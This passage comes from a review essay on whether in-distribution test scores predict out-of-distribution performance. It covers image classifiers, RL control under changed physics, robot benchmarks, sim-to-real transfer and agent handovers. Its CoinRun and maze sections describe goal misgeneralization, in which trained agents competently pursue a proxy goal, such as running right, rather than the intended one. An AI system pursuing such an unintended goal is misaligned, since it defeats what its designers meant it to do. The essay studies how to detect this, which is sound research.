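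These checks make it unlikely that the subsets are a statistical accident, at least for the datasets with large ones, but they do not show that the subsets correspond to a real source of data. The researchers held out models but not images, so OODSelect gives no rule for deciding whether a new X-ray belongs to the failing kind. Salaudeen and colleagues partly address this with medical records, reporting that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. But one such label applied to 68% of the selected X-rays, only modestly more than the 61% in the full set. For the photo datasets, they had AI models describe what set the selected images apart. The OOD images in PACS are sketches, yet one description was "extreme weather conditions", and the researchers acknowledge that these descriptions were not reliable.

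The negative correlation also depends on what the models trained on. Models that learn from images and text together, and were not trained specifically on these datasets, showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this does not prove the models are robust, because both tests may be equally unfamiliar to them or both may have been in their training data.

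Salaudeen and colleagues have also softened their published claim. In the conference record, they write that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of mixing unlike examples, while in another version they write that it "is often an artifact".

Still, a failing subset can matter even when it is mixed with other cases. Suppose model B beats model A on the ID test, but scores one point lower than A on the selected X-rays and six points higher on the rest. If the selected X-rays make up 77% of cases, B leads by about 0.6 points overall. At a hospital where they make up 90%, A leads by 0.3 points. The order changes at about 86%. For a dataset like PACS, where the failing subset is only 6% of the images, the mix would have to change far more before the model with the higher ID score did worse overall.

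## What has been measured in control and robotics

Researchers can give a simulated robot an ID test by drawing physical constants such as mass and friction from the training range, and an OOD test by drawing them from outside it. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) reports RL agents' scores on both tests for six tasks. Four were small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and two required simulated robots to walk.

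### Physics outside the training range

Packer and colleagues built three versions of every task. The fixed version always used the same physical constants. The random version drew new constants for each episode from a range around the fixed values, and the extreme version drew them from one range below that and one above it. For example, joint friction for the walking robot HalfCheetah was 0.8 in the fixed version, 0.5 to 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version. An agent's score was the share of episodes in which it reached a set goal, such as walking 20 meters.

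Packer and colleagues tested two standard RL algorithms, A2C and PPO, on their own and with each of two methods meant to help agents cope with changing physics. EPOpt concentrates training on the 10% of episodes with the lowest reward. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts beyond one episode, so that it can adapt to the physics it encounters. They used a feed-forward network, which has no memory, and a recurrent one, which does. RL² works only with the recurrent network, so there were ten combinations. They repeated the whole experiment five times, including the search for good training settings.

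Their interpolation score is an ID score: agents trained on the random version and faced new draws from it in the test. Their extrapolation score combines three shifts in a geometric mean,

$$\text{extrapolation} = \left(s_{\text{fixed}\to\text{random}} \cdot s_{\text{fixed}\to\text{extreme}} \cdot s_{\text{random}\to\text{extreme}}\right)^{1/3}$$

where each s is a success rate and the arrow points from the training version to the test version. The table gives averages over the six tasks in percent, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

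| Method | Network | Interpolation (ID) | Extrapolation (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt-PPO | Feed-forward | 85.15 ± 6.59 | 59.26 ± 5.81 |
| A2C | Feed-forward | 76.63 ± 1.48 | 63.72 ± 2.08 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 72.22 ± 2.95 | 60.76 ± 2.80 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 70.57 ± 6.67 | 48.37 ± 3.21 |
| RL²-A2C | Recurrent | 46.32 ± 4.71 | 33.54 ± 4.64 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 41.03 ± 6.59 | 21.59 ± 10.08 |
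| RL²-PPO | Recurrent | 29.93 ± 8.97 | 21.36 ± 4.41 |
| EPOpt-A2C | Recurrent | 20.89 ± 1.39 | 5.42 ± 0.24 |
| EPOpt-PPO | Recurrent | 15.40 ± 3.86 | 9.99 ± 7.39 |
| EPOpt-A2C | Feed-forward | 7.68 ± 0.61 | 2.35 ± 1.59 |

Across all ten methods, the correlation between ID and OOD scores is about 0.98, and 42 of the 45 pairs of methods rank in the same order on both tests. That is as strong as many of the results for image classifiers. But among the four methods with the best ID scores, the correlation is only about 0.43. EPOpt-PPO has the best ID score but comes third on the OOD test, behind both versions of A2C.

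### How failed training raises a correlation

Much of the high correlation comes from methods that failed to learn some of the tasks. An agent that cannot walk under familiar physics will not walk under unfamiliar physics, so it scores close to zero on both tests. EPOpt-A2C with the feed-forward network scored exactly zero on both tests in four of the six tasks. Scores averaged over tasks largely reflect how many tasks a method learned at all.

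In HalfCheetah, five of the ten methods learned to walk and had ID scores between 62% and 99%. The other five scored 21% or less. The correlation between ID and OOD scores is 0.97 over all ten methods but 0.37 over the five that learned to walk. Feed-forward PPO scored 95% on the ID test and RL²-A2C scored 62%, but their OOD scores were 39% and 41%, respectively.

The narrower range of ID scores among the best methods also lowers the correlation, by an amount that can be estimated. Suppose OOD scores follow a straight line with a constant amount of scatter around it. If the spread of ID scores shrinks by a factor u, the correlation changes from r to r′ according to

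$$\frac{r'^2}{1-r'^2} = u^2 \cdot \frac{r^2}{1-r^2}$$

In the table, the standard deviation of the ID scores is 28.0 points for all ten methods and 6.5 for the best four, so u is about 0.23. With the unrounded correlation of 0.977, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.73 for the best four. The measured correlation is lower, at 0.43, but with only four points the difference could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence that the relation no longer holds for good agents. The cause matters little to someone choosing among those agents, because the scatter around the line is as large as the differences between them.

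The change of winner is also fragile, because it depends on one task, Pendulum. Without Pendulum, the four best methods score as follows.

| Method | ID, five tasks | OOD, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EPOpt-PPO, feed-forward | 86.7 | 60.2 |
| PPO, feed-forward | 78.3 | 58.0 |
| A2C, feed-forward | 72.0 | 58.4 |
| A2C, recurrent | 66.7 | 57.0 |

EPOpt-PPO now leads on both tests, and the correlation among the four rises from 0.43 to 0.91. However, a 20-point range on the ID test corresponds to only about 3 points on the OOD test, so a better ID score brings very little extra OOD success.

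Unstable training explains part of the Pendulum results. EPOpt-PPO averaged 77% on the ID test with a standard deviation of 39 points, which is what four runs near 97% and one at zero would produce. Feed-forward PPO never succeeded when it was both trained and tested on the fixed version. It scored 32% on the ID test but zero on OOD. The OOD score is a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its parts is zero, so agents that failed to train on the fixed version could bring it to zero even if agents trained on the random version had some success.

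More generally, the comparison is weak because the ID score comes from agents trained with varying physics, while two of the three parts of the OOD score come from agents trained with fixed physics. Only the third part comes from the same agents as the ID score, and the combined figure does not report their results separately. The spread between runs is also large. On the OOD test, feed-forward A2C beat EPOpt-PPO by 4.5 points, only about 1.6 times the standard error of that difference, so even with Pendulum included it is uncertain which of them performs better under new physics.

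Values outside the training range are not always harder. In MountainCar, where a car must get up a hill, feed-forward A2C succeeded in 84% of ID episodes and scored 90% on the OOD test. Packer and colleagues suspected that many of the extreme settings were easy because they combined a light car with a strong push. A map of the rewards supported this, since rewards were highest where the push was strong.

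### When the shift reaches the camera encoder

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained far more agents and scored all of them on both kinds of test. The robot was a simulated finger with three joints in a bowl-shaped arena. It had to reach a cube in one task and push the cube to a target position in the other.

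Träuble and colleagues first trained an encoder on simulated pictures of the scene to compress each camera image into ten numbers. They then kept the encoder fixed and used RL to train a policy to move the finger, given these numbers and the joint angles and velocities. They trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies, with many random seeds for each encoder.

The encoders were trained on cubes in eight colors, but the policies were trained on only four of those colors. Träuble and colleagues ran two OOD tests with cubes, one in colors used to train only the encoder and one in colors used to train neither. They ran each policy for 200 episodes per test and compared the rewards by rank correlation.

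On both tasks, policies with higher ID reward also tended to have higher OOD reward when the colors were new only to the policy. When the colors were new to the encoder too, ID reward no longer predicted OOD reward. Both tests used the same task, physics and algorithm and changed only the color of the cube, but they differed in whether the encoder had learned to handle that color.

The narrow range of ID scores may have weakened their correlation with reward on colors new to the encoder, but it is unlikely to be the only reason the correlation was missing. In the reaching task, every policy scored almost perfectly, so chance variation in the test episodes could have decided much of their order. But the same scores did predict reward on colors that were new only to the policy, so their differences were not pure noise. In the pushing task, ID scores varied more but still did not predict reward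 on colors new to the encoder.

Underspecification is a more plausible cause. Encoders that work equally well on familiar colors can produce different outputs for a new one, and some may get the cube's position wrong. A policy cannot reach the cube if it is given the wrong position, however well it has learned to move the finger. An ID test uses only familiar colors, so it cannot identify which encoders will fail on new ones.

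A change in training can improve OOD performance while lowering ID performance. Träuble and colleagues repeated all the policy training with L1 regularization on the first layer, which adds a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. This generally raised performance on both sets of new colors but lowered it on the training colors, negligibly in the reaching task and considerably in the pushing task.

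### A cheap test under the same shift

Träuble and colleagues found a better predictor of out-of-distribution performance by testing the encoder separately. They trained a small network to predict properties of the scene, such as the cube's position and the joint angles, from the encoder's ten output numbers. They then measured the network's errors on images with colors absent from its training data. They chose these colors to match the shift the policies would face, so in the harder test the colors were also absent from the encoder's training data.

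Encoders with smaller errors produced policies with higher reward under the corresponding shift. The correlation was stronger when the colors were new to the encoder, which is where ID reward failed to predict OOD reward. It came mainly from how well the small network recovered the cube's position and rotation, which the policy needs in both tasks. The test requires only a few labeled images. Training a policy to reach the cube takes about 1,000 times as much computation as training the small network, and training one to push the cube takes roughly 10,000 times as much.

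Measures of the encoder on familiar images did not work as well. Reconstruction error on these images predicted reward on colors new only to the policy, but not on colors new to both the policy and the encoder. So the test did better because it included the shift, not just because it examined the encoder instead of the policy. It is a small OOD test, and a developer can use it only if they know roughly what will change and have some labeled examples of it.

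How large a change looked to a human was also a poor guide to its effect. When Träuble and colleagues replaced the cube with a sphere in one of the training colors, every policy they tested brought the finger within 5 centimeters of the sphere on average, although neither the encoders nor the policies had ever seen a sphere. When the sphere's color was also new to the encoder, the share of policies that did this fell to almost 70%.

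### Robot benchmarks in 2026

Robotics has since moved towards large networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Several recent benchmarks publish ID and OOD success rates for the same policies. However, most of these policies learn by imitation rather than RL, which means they are trained with supervised learning to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. The benchmarks can therefore show whether ID success still predicts OOD success when a policy's actions affect what it sees next, but not how learning from rewards affects that relation.

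*HUMANO* (Fu, Bai et al., 2026) tested six policies on 100 simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, such as picking up a bottle or pushing a chair. The policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task, then attempted each task 25 times under familiar conditions and 25 times under each of seven shifts. The shifts were distracting objects, changed lighting, a changed background, a changed camera angle, reworded instructions, blurred images and a different starting position for the robot.

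X Square Robot, a robotics company, compared four policies on 38 simulated tabletop tasks in *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). The training demonstrations and the ID test used a plain green booth. The OOD tests changed the surroundings and, depending on the task, the objects, instructions or hardware. The table gives overall success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Policy | ID | OOD | Share of ID success kept |
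|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANO | GR00T N1.7 | 28.5 | 20.0 | 70% |
| HUMANO | π0.5 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 74% |
| HUMANO | Ψ0 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 63% |
| HUMANO | ACT | 11.2 | 5.4 | 48% |
| HUMANO | Flow Matching | 9.2 | 5.7 | 62% |
| HUMANO | Diffusion Policy | 4.6 | 2.5 | 54% |
| X2Real | wall-oss-preview | 53.9 | 34.3 | 64% |
| X2Real | π0.5 | 26.1 | 16.1 | 62% |
| X2Real | DreamZero | 4.9 | 3.5 | 71% |
| X2Real | Wall-OSS-0.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 78% |

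The policies rank in almost the same order on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. In HUMANO, only ACT and Flow Matching swap places, and their OOD scores differ by just 0.3 points. The correlation between ID and OOD success across the six policies is 0.99. In X2Real, all four policies keep the same rank. X Square Robot's own models came first and last, and the first-place model is internal.

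The wide range of ability among the policies helps these figures, as it did in the results of Packer and colleagues. The best policy in HUMANO succeeded about six times as often as the worst on the ID test, and the best in X2Real about thirteen times as often. Two of the four policies in X2Real hardly ever completed a task. A buyer would more likely be choosing between policies like GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which were 4.6 points apart on HUMANO's ID test. GR00T N1.7 stayed ahead under six of the seven shifts, but π0.5 scored higher when the camera angle changed, with 14.3% against 11.0%. A buyer who planned to mount the camera differently would therefore choose the worse policy by relying on the ID score.

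The OOD averages also hide large differences between shifts. Averaged over the six HUMANO policies, success was 15.4% on the ID test, 14.7% with reworded instructions and 3.9% with blurred images. X2Real lists the same ID scores for four language tasks, which evidently share one ID test. On that test, wall-oss-preview succeeded in 87.5% of episodes, but its OOD success on the four tasks was 75%, 57.5%, 52.5% and 2.5%. The lowest score was for instructions that contained a negation. No policy exceeded 2.5% on that task, so ID scores could not help to rank the policies there.

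In one X2Real task, picking up objects from a turntable, all four policies did better OOD than ID, and wall-oss-preview went from 0% ID to 32.5% OOD. Results like this were rare in X2Real, but they show that a policy that fails an ID test can still succeed in some OOD trials.

Training the same policy in different ways can show whether raising its ID score also raises its OOD score. Fu and colleagues gave GR00T N1.7 extra pretraining on the demonstrations for all their tasks before fine-tuning it on the ten basic ones. Its ID success on those ten rose from 21.6% to 54.4%, and its average OOD success rose from 15.7% to 41.4%. When the extra pretraining used a different humanoid dataset, ID success was 16.4% and average OOD success was 9.5%. A developer relying on ID scores would have chosen the better training data here, but would have rejected a useful penalty in Träuble and colleagues' experiment.

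X Square Robot also tested GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that received camera images and issued movement commands. It succeeded in 36.2% of OOD episodes, compared with 34.3% for wall-oss-preview, the best policy trained on the demonstrations. However, each environment had only ten episodes, and the simulation paused for more than 30 seconds at a time while the model reasoned. The report gives no ID score for GPT-6-Astra, so a ranking by ID score would have left it out even though it did as well as wall-oss-preview under the shift.

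### From one kind of shift to another

In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested whether success under one shift predicts success under another, using a physical robot arm and tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. They sorted shifts by whether they changed what the robot sees, the wording of the instruction, the movement the task requires, or some combination. For each pair of shifts, they calculated how closely different policies' success rates under one shift matched their success rates under the other.

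| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Both change only what the robot sees | 0.84 |
| Both change only the instruction | −0.07 |
| Both change what it sees and the required movement | 0.36 |
| Both change the instruction and the required movement | 0.87 |
| The two shifts belong to different groups | 0.02 |

Success with a differently colored sink predicts success with a differently colored plate fairly well, but it barely predicts success with a harder instruction. Gao and colleagues suggest that shifts in wording have little in common because they require different kinds of reasoning, such as understanding a synonym or knowing which object is orange. Their main comparison covered only three policies, with five trials per condition, so the exact correlations are very uncertain.

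In HUMANO, by contrast, the policies' ranking stayed nearly the same under all seven shifts. Most of those shifts changed only the image, which would put them in a group where Gao and colleagues also found strong agreement. The policies also differed more in general ability, and a policy that can barely grasp an object will do badly under any shift.

Training on more data does not improve performance under every shift. Gao and colleagues compared two versions of the policy OpenVLA, one trained on much more robot data than the other. On shifts that changed both the view and the required movement, the version with more data had an average success rate of 48%, compared with 22% for the other. It was not significantly better when the camera moved or when an instruction referred to several objects.

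### From simulation to a physical robot

Many developers care most about the shift from a simulator to a real robot, because each real trial takes time and can damage the robot. Träuble and colleagues ran 960 of their reaching policies on a physical robot finger without further training. The cube was red, a training color, but the encoders had not been trained on real camera images. Policies that had earned more reward in simulation with colors new to their encoder also earned more on the real robot. The encoder test also predicted reward on the real robot, especially when it used real images.

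The 960 policies shared 96 encoders, so they were not 960 independent cases. Träuble and colleagues then picked 50 policies whose encoders had done well on the quick test and tried them on green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 centimeters of the cube on average. They did not test policies with poor encoders on these cubes, so the result does not show how much the selection helped.

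Fu and colleagues ran a smaller comparison of three imitation policies, which they trained in simulation on four tasks and then ran on a humanoid robot. Average success in simulation was 62.5% for π0.5, 67.5% for Ψ0 and 72.5% for GR00T N1.7. The policies ranked the same way on the robot, with 27.5%, 32.5% and 45%. But each policy had only 40 real trials, so π0.5 and Ψ0 differed by just two successes. Ψ0 was also well behind π0.5 in the main benchmark, where each policy learned a whole group of tasks at once, so the order of these two on an ID test depended on how many tasks they learned together.

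X Square Robot tested one policy on eight tasks and reports a correlation of 0.84 between progress scores in its simulator and on real robots. The policy was trained only on real demonstrations, so the shift was from real robots to simulation. For complete success, the correlation was 0.74 across all eight tasks and 0.96 on the five easier ones. The policy struggled in simulation with the other three, which required precision. In one of these, placing glasses on a shelf, it succeeded in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones. A failed attempt in simulation could fold the legs of the glasses, leaving the policy in a situation it could not handle.

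A correlation across tasks shows that the same tasks are hard in simulation and on the robot, but not that the better of two policies in simulation will also be better on the robot. For example, one policy could score 90%, 60% and 30% on three tasks in simulation and 50%, 30% and 10% on the robot, while another scored 80%, 50% and 20% in simulation and 70%, 50% and 30% on the robot. Each policy's scores in the two settings would be perfectly correlated across tasks, even though the first policy was better on every task in simulation and the second was better on every task on the robot.

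## How agents pass held-out levels and fail when the generator changes

Testing on held-out levels cannot reveal that an agent relies on a regularity of the level generator, because the held-out levels have the same regularity. In CoinRun, for example, the generator puts the coin at the far right of every level, whatever the seed.

Suppose two agents score alike on most levels, but on certain levels their mean returns differ by Δ. If these levels make up a share α of the ID test and a share β of the OOD test, then

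$$R_{\text{ID}}(\pi_1) - R_{\text{ID}}(\pi_2) = \alpha\Delta, \qquad R_{\text{OOD}}(\pi_1) - R_{\text{OOD}}(\pi_2) = \beta\Delta$$

When α is zero, the two agents have the same ID score however large Δ is. Testing on more held-out levels gives a more precise estimate of αΔ, but only a change to the generator can raise α.

### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) made such a change to CoinRun in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels of the original game for 200 million steps, then tested it without further training on levels with the coin at a random reachable place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles on its way to the right-hand end, but it often ran past the coin and collected it mainly by accident. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation because the agent had trained on so many levels.

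They counted two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In a goal failure, it misses the coin but reaches the end. Both earn a return of zero, so the OOD score alone cannot distinguish them. Researchers now call the second kind goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent under distribution shift but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach.

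Koch and colleagues say an agent has a goal if assuming so helps predict its behavior, whether or not the network stores anything like a goal. They also traced which parts of the screen most affected the network's estimate of future reward. The end wall appeared to matter more than the coin, although the coin sometimes had an effect.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with another RL algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten training runs. They also tested the agent with an invisible coin, and its reward hardly changed, so the coins it did collect were evidently ones that lay in its path. Their definition of goal misgeneralization is stricter because it also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training would be enough for it to do the task well. If an agent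 needed long retraining to reach coins on high ledges, they would call that a failure of capability.

An agent can collect many displaced coins without seeking them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent as Koch and colleagues had and tested it on 50,000 levels with random coin positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that ignored the screen and cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent's extra 3.63 points may come entirely from avoiding monsters and pits. Without the baseline, a reader could easily take 59% as evidence that the agent had partly learned to seek the coin. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs considerably from the one reported by Koch and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

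### What a few displaced coins do to the ID score

Real generators may break their own rules occasionally, so an invented example with rare exceptions is more realistic than one with none. Suppose a coin-seeker and a right-runner both finish 95% of levels, and a coin is worth 10 points. When the coin is not at the end, the right-runner meets it on 30% of the levels it finishes, so it averages 2.85 points on these levels and the coin-seeker averages 9.5. If 2% of test levels have a displaced coin, the right-runner's overall mean is

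$$0.98 \times 9.5 + 0.02 \times 2.85 \approx 9.37$$

which is only 0.13 points below the coin-seeker's. The number of episodes each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{d^2}$$

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two agents' returns.

| Share of test levels with a displaced coin | Difference in mean return | Episodes needed per agent |
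|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.1% | 0.007 | 1.7 million |
| 2% | 0.13 | 4,700 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 270 |
| 100% | 6.65 | 5 |

The formula is only approximate for numbers as small as five, and an exact test would need about ten levels. Still, ten levels from an edited generator are as informative here as thousands from the original.

A tester who looked at individual episodes would be more likely to catch this failure than one who compared averages, but only if they knew to look for levels finished without the coin. When the coin is displaced in 2% of levels, the right-runner finishes a level without collecting it in about 1.3% of episodes, so a tester would need about 225 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

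A small difference in skill can also reverse the ranking. Running right is simpler than finding a coin, so the right-runner might finish 97% of levels instead of 95%. It would then average 9.56 on the ID test, and the coin-seeker 9.50. The right-runner would average 2.9 with every coin displaced, and the coin-seeker 9.5. Testing on more held-out levels would only make the tester more confident in choosing the wrong agent.

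### How many displaced coins training needs

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, then tested them all on levels where it was always placed randomly. Goal failures became rarer as the percentage rose, and at 2% they were already about a third as frequent as at 0%. Capability failures became more frequent, so the agents' success rate rose by less than goal failures fell.

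Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in it. They extrapolated successfully, since most of the test positions were outside the training range. But the training signal was much stronger than in the 2% experiment. Coins were placed at multiples of 10% of the level's length, so they could be at 80, 90 or 100%, and in about two-thirds of training levels the coin was short of the end.

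Later work shows that 2% is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. They prove that training can permit the wrong goal whenever such levels are rare. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training stops at some policy within ε of the best possible average return. A policy that is perfect on ordinary levels but pursues the wrong goal on distinguishing ones loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level. If those levels make up a share α of the total, its average return is at most α below the best possible, so training may stop at this policy when α is no larger than ε. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, which depends on which solutions the network and the algorithm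 favor.

Their experiments used small mazes in which a simulated mouse had to reach cheese or open chests with keys. For each task they wrote one generator for ordinary levels and one for distinguishing levels, then trained agents on a mix of the two. Distinguishing levels made up 0.001% to 10% of the mix, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In one task the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and agents went to the corner instead of the cheese until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10%. The task with keys and chests also required about 10%, but about 1% was enough in a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

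Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that choose levels by regret, the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods replay those levels more often. With a distinguishing share of 1%, every regret-based method they tried avoided the corner mistake, while agents trained the ordinary way did not. On an ID test with the same 1% share, the mistake could lower the return by at most 1% of the maximum, so the methods' ID scores would barely differ.

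The approach depends on a good estimate of regret. Given the exact best possible return, the most flexible method was robust in all three tasks whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. When it had to estimate that return from the best result so far, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The approach also cannot replay a kind of level that never appears. When the share was zero, the method succeeded only if it could create distinguishing levels by editing others, which amounts to changing the generator.

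### Which rule the agent picks up

In CoinRun and in a maze where the cheese was always in one corner, Koch and colleagues' agents learned to go to a position instead of an object. The researchers suspected that a position is simpler to learn because it translates directly into movements. In another maze, they placed a yellow gem at random during training so that the agent couldn't rely on position. At test time the agent had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always went to the star. The training reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow objects and seeking gems, so something other than the reward determined the agent's preference for yellow.

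Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given color and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents had one goal object, and the rest learned a first goal and then a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs with 100 episodes per pair. To see whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object A a score s_A for each agent and assumed that

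$$P(\text{agent chooses } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agent to choose consistently between objects.

The agents' training history explained much of the pattern. Agents were still attracted to features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them, and reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change an agent's preferences considerably. An ID test on the second task would not measure either effect. Brown and Young built a simple model that simulates how a few preferences change during training. It predicted the agents' OOD choices well from the sequence of training goals alone, including for kinds of sequence it had not been fitted to.

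Shape usually mattered more than color in these mazes, whereas Koch and colleagues' agent had preferred color. The preferred feature therefore seems to depend on details of the images and training, so a developer could not safely assume that either result holds in another game. Both studies used deliberately simple settings, and neither shows how often the problem arises in practice.

### From generated levels to human-designed ones

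The coin experiments change one rule chosen in advance, but levels made by people can differ from generated ones in many ways at once. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues wrote generators for four arcade-style games after studying each game's five human-designed levels. They trained agents with A2C only on generated levels and tested them on both generated and human-designed ones.

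Each generator had a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Some agents trained at difficulty 1 throughout. For the others, difficulty started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The table gives mean scores after the longest training runs, as a percentage of the maximum possible score.

| Game | Training difficulty | Generated levels at difficulty 1 | Human-designed levels |
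|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | Fixed | 63% | 62% |
| Solarfox | Adaptive | 41% | 38% |
| Zelda | Fixed | 64% | 17% |
| Zelda | Adaptive | 66% | 29% |
| Frogs | Fixed | 0% | 0% |
| Frogs | Adaptive | 57% | 0% |
| Boulderdash | Fixed | 28% | 14% |
| Boulderdash | Adaptive | 16% | 4% |

Three agents scored between 57% and 64% on generated levels but performed very differently on human-designed ones. The Solarfox agent kept its score, the Zelda agent lost about three-quarters of its score, and the Frogs agent never won. We can therefore infer little about an agent's score on human-designed levels from its score on generated ones unless we already know how the two kinds of levels compare in that game.

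Within each game, the ranking of the two training methods never reversed, though in Frogs both scored zero on the human-designed levels. In Boulderdash, the adaptive agent did no better than random play on the human-designed levels. Two methods per game are too few to establish much, and the fixed-difficulty result for Solarfox comes from a single training run. The adaptive agents in Solarfox and Boulderdash also never reached difficulty 1 in training, so even the generated test levels were partly out of distribution for them.

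To see why transfer varied, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels per game, reduced each level's layout to two numbers and looked for clusters. The human-designed Boulderdash levels were all far from the generated ones, apparently because they had a fixed amount of open space while the generator made varied caves. One human-designed Frogs level started with a river, which no generated level did, but the agent also failed on the other four, and the researchers could not determine why. In Zelda, scores fell sharply even though the human-designed levels were not outliers, so similar layouts evidently don't guarantee similar performance.

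### States that other agents reach

An agent's actions affect what it sees, so a shift can also occur when the generator and the rules stay the same. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid while monsters chased it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters almost always remained at the end. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, because it had hardly ever been in a grid without monsters during training. Testing it on held-out 25-step episodes would not have revealed the problem, however many were used. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

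In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) looked for such gaps in simulated walking robots. They let one trained agent control the robot for a while, then handed control to another agent trained independently in the same environment. They took the handover states only from the first agent's better episodes, to make sure the states were manageable. They counted the second agent as failing if the robot fell within a set number of steps. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms in each of four environments.

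On the humanoid robot, PPO agents failed 3.9% of the time when started from their own states and 81.6% of the time when started from those of other PPO agents. Agents trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages varied actions, failed 0.92% of the time from their own states and 38.0% from those of other SAC agents. Different agents' states hardly overlapped, even when the agents had used the same algorithm. Each agent balanced the robot's upper body in its own posture, and an agent taking over from another had to change the robot's posture without letting it fall. On the four-legged robot, which is hard to tip over, agents failed at most 10% of the time from other agents' states.

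In the two-legged Walker2d environment, PPO agents never failed from their own states, while SAC agents failed 0.78% of the time. From other agents' states, PPO agents failed far more often than SAC agents, at 70 to 87% compared with 14 to 27%. The failure rates from agents' own states are so low that their order may be due to chance, but they did not predict the large difference from other agents' states.

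On the humanoid, changing how SAC agents trained likewise had little effect on their ordinary scores but a large effect on their scores after a handover. One variant started some training episodes from states that 16 previously trained SAC agents had reached. Another, called Self-Trajectory Augmentation, started some episodes from the agent's own earlier states, favoring those where its current estimate of the return was low.

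| Training | Ordinary return | Ordinary failures | Failures from other SAC agents' states | Failures from PPO agents' states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 5,650 | 0.62% | 38.0% | 48.8% |
| SAC with states from 16 other agents | 5,695 | 2.65% | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| SAC with Self-Trajectory Augmentation | 5,899 | 0.45% | 5.77% | 9.95% |

The methods' ordinary returns differ by about 4%, which is within the variation between training runs, but their failure rates after a handover differ by a factor of five or more. A developer who compared only ordinary returns would have little reason to prefer the last method, although it ranks first on both tests.

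A relay test measures recovery from unfamiliar but manageable positions, which matters if, for example, a self-driving system takes over from a person. Lan and colleagues did not test whether it predicts performance under changes in physics or appearance. But a developer can create the shift by training a few more agents, without guessing which of the generator's rules will stop holding.

### Is a test with displaced coins fair?

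The coin was at the end of every training level, so "run right" fit the training levels as well as "get the coin" did. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent not to run past a coin placed elsewhere, but they answer that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard.

Irpan and Song (2019) argue in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a generalization benchmark should allow a single policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Researchers usually take this for granted in supervised learning, because the correct label for a photograph does not change between training and testing. In RL, this condition can fail. Suppose a test changes gravity and the agent observes only the positions and speeds of its joints at one moment. The best action for the same observation may differ between weak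 and strong gravity, and a policy without memory then cannot choose the best action in both cases.

Irpan and Song concentrate on tests from the training distribution, but their principle also applies to a changed generator. CoinRun with displaced coins satisfies it because the coin is visible and a policy that heads for it is optimal wherever it lies. By contrast, the training reward does not determine whether an agent should choose a yellow star or a red gem. The choice reveals the agent's preference, but whether that preference counts as a failure depends on what the designer intended.

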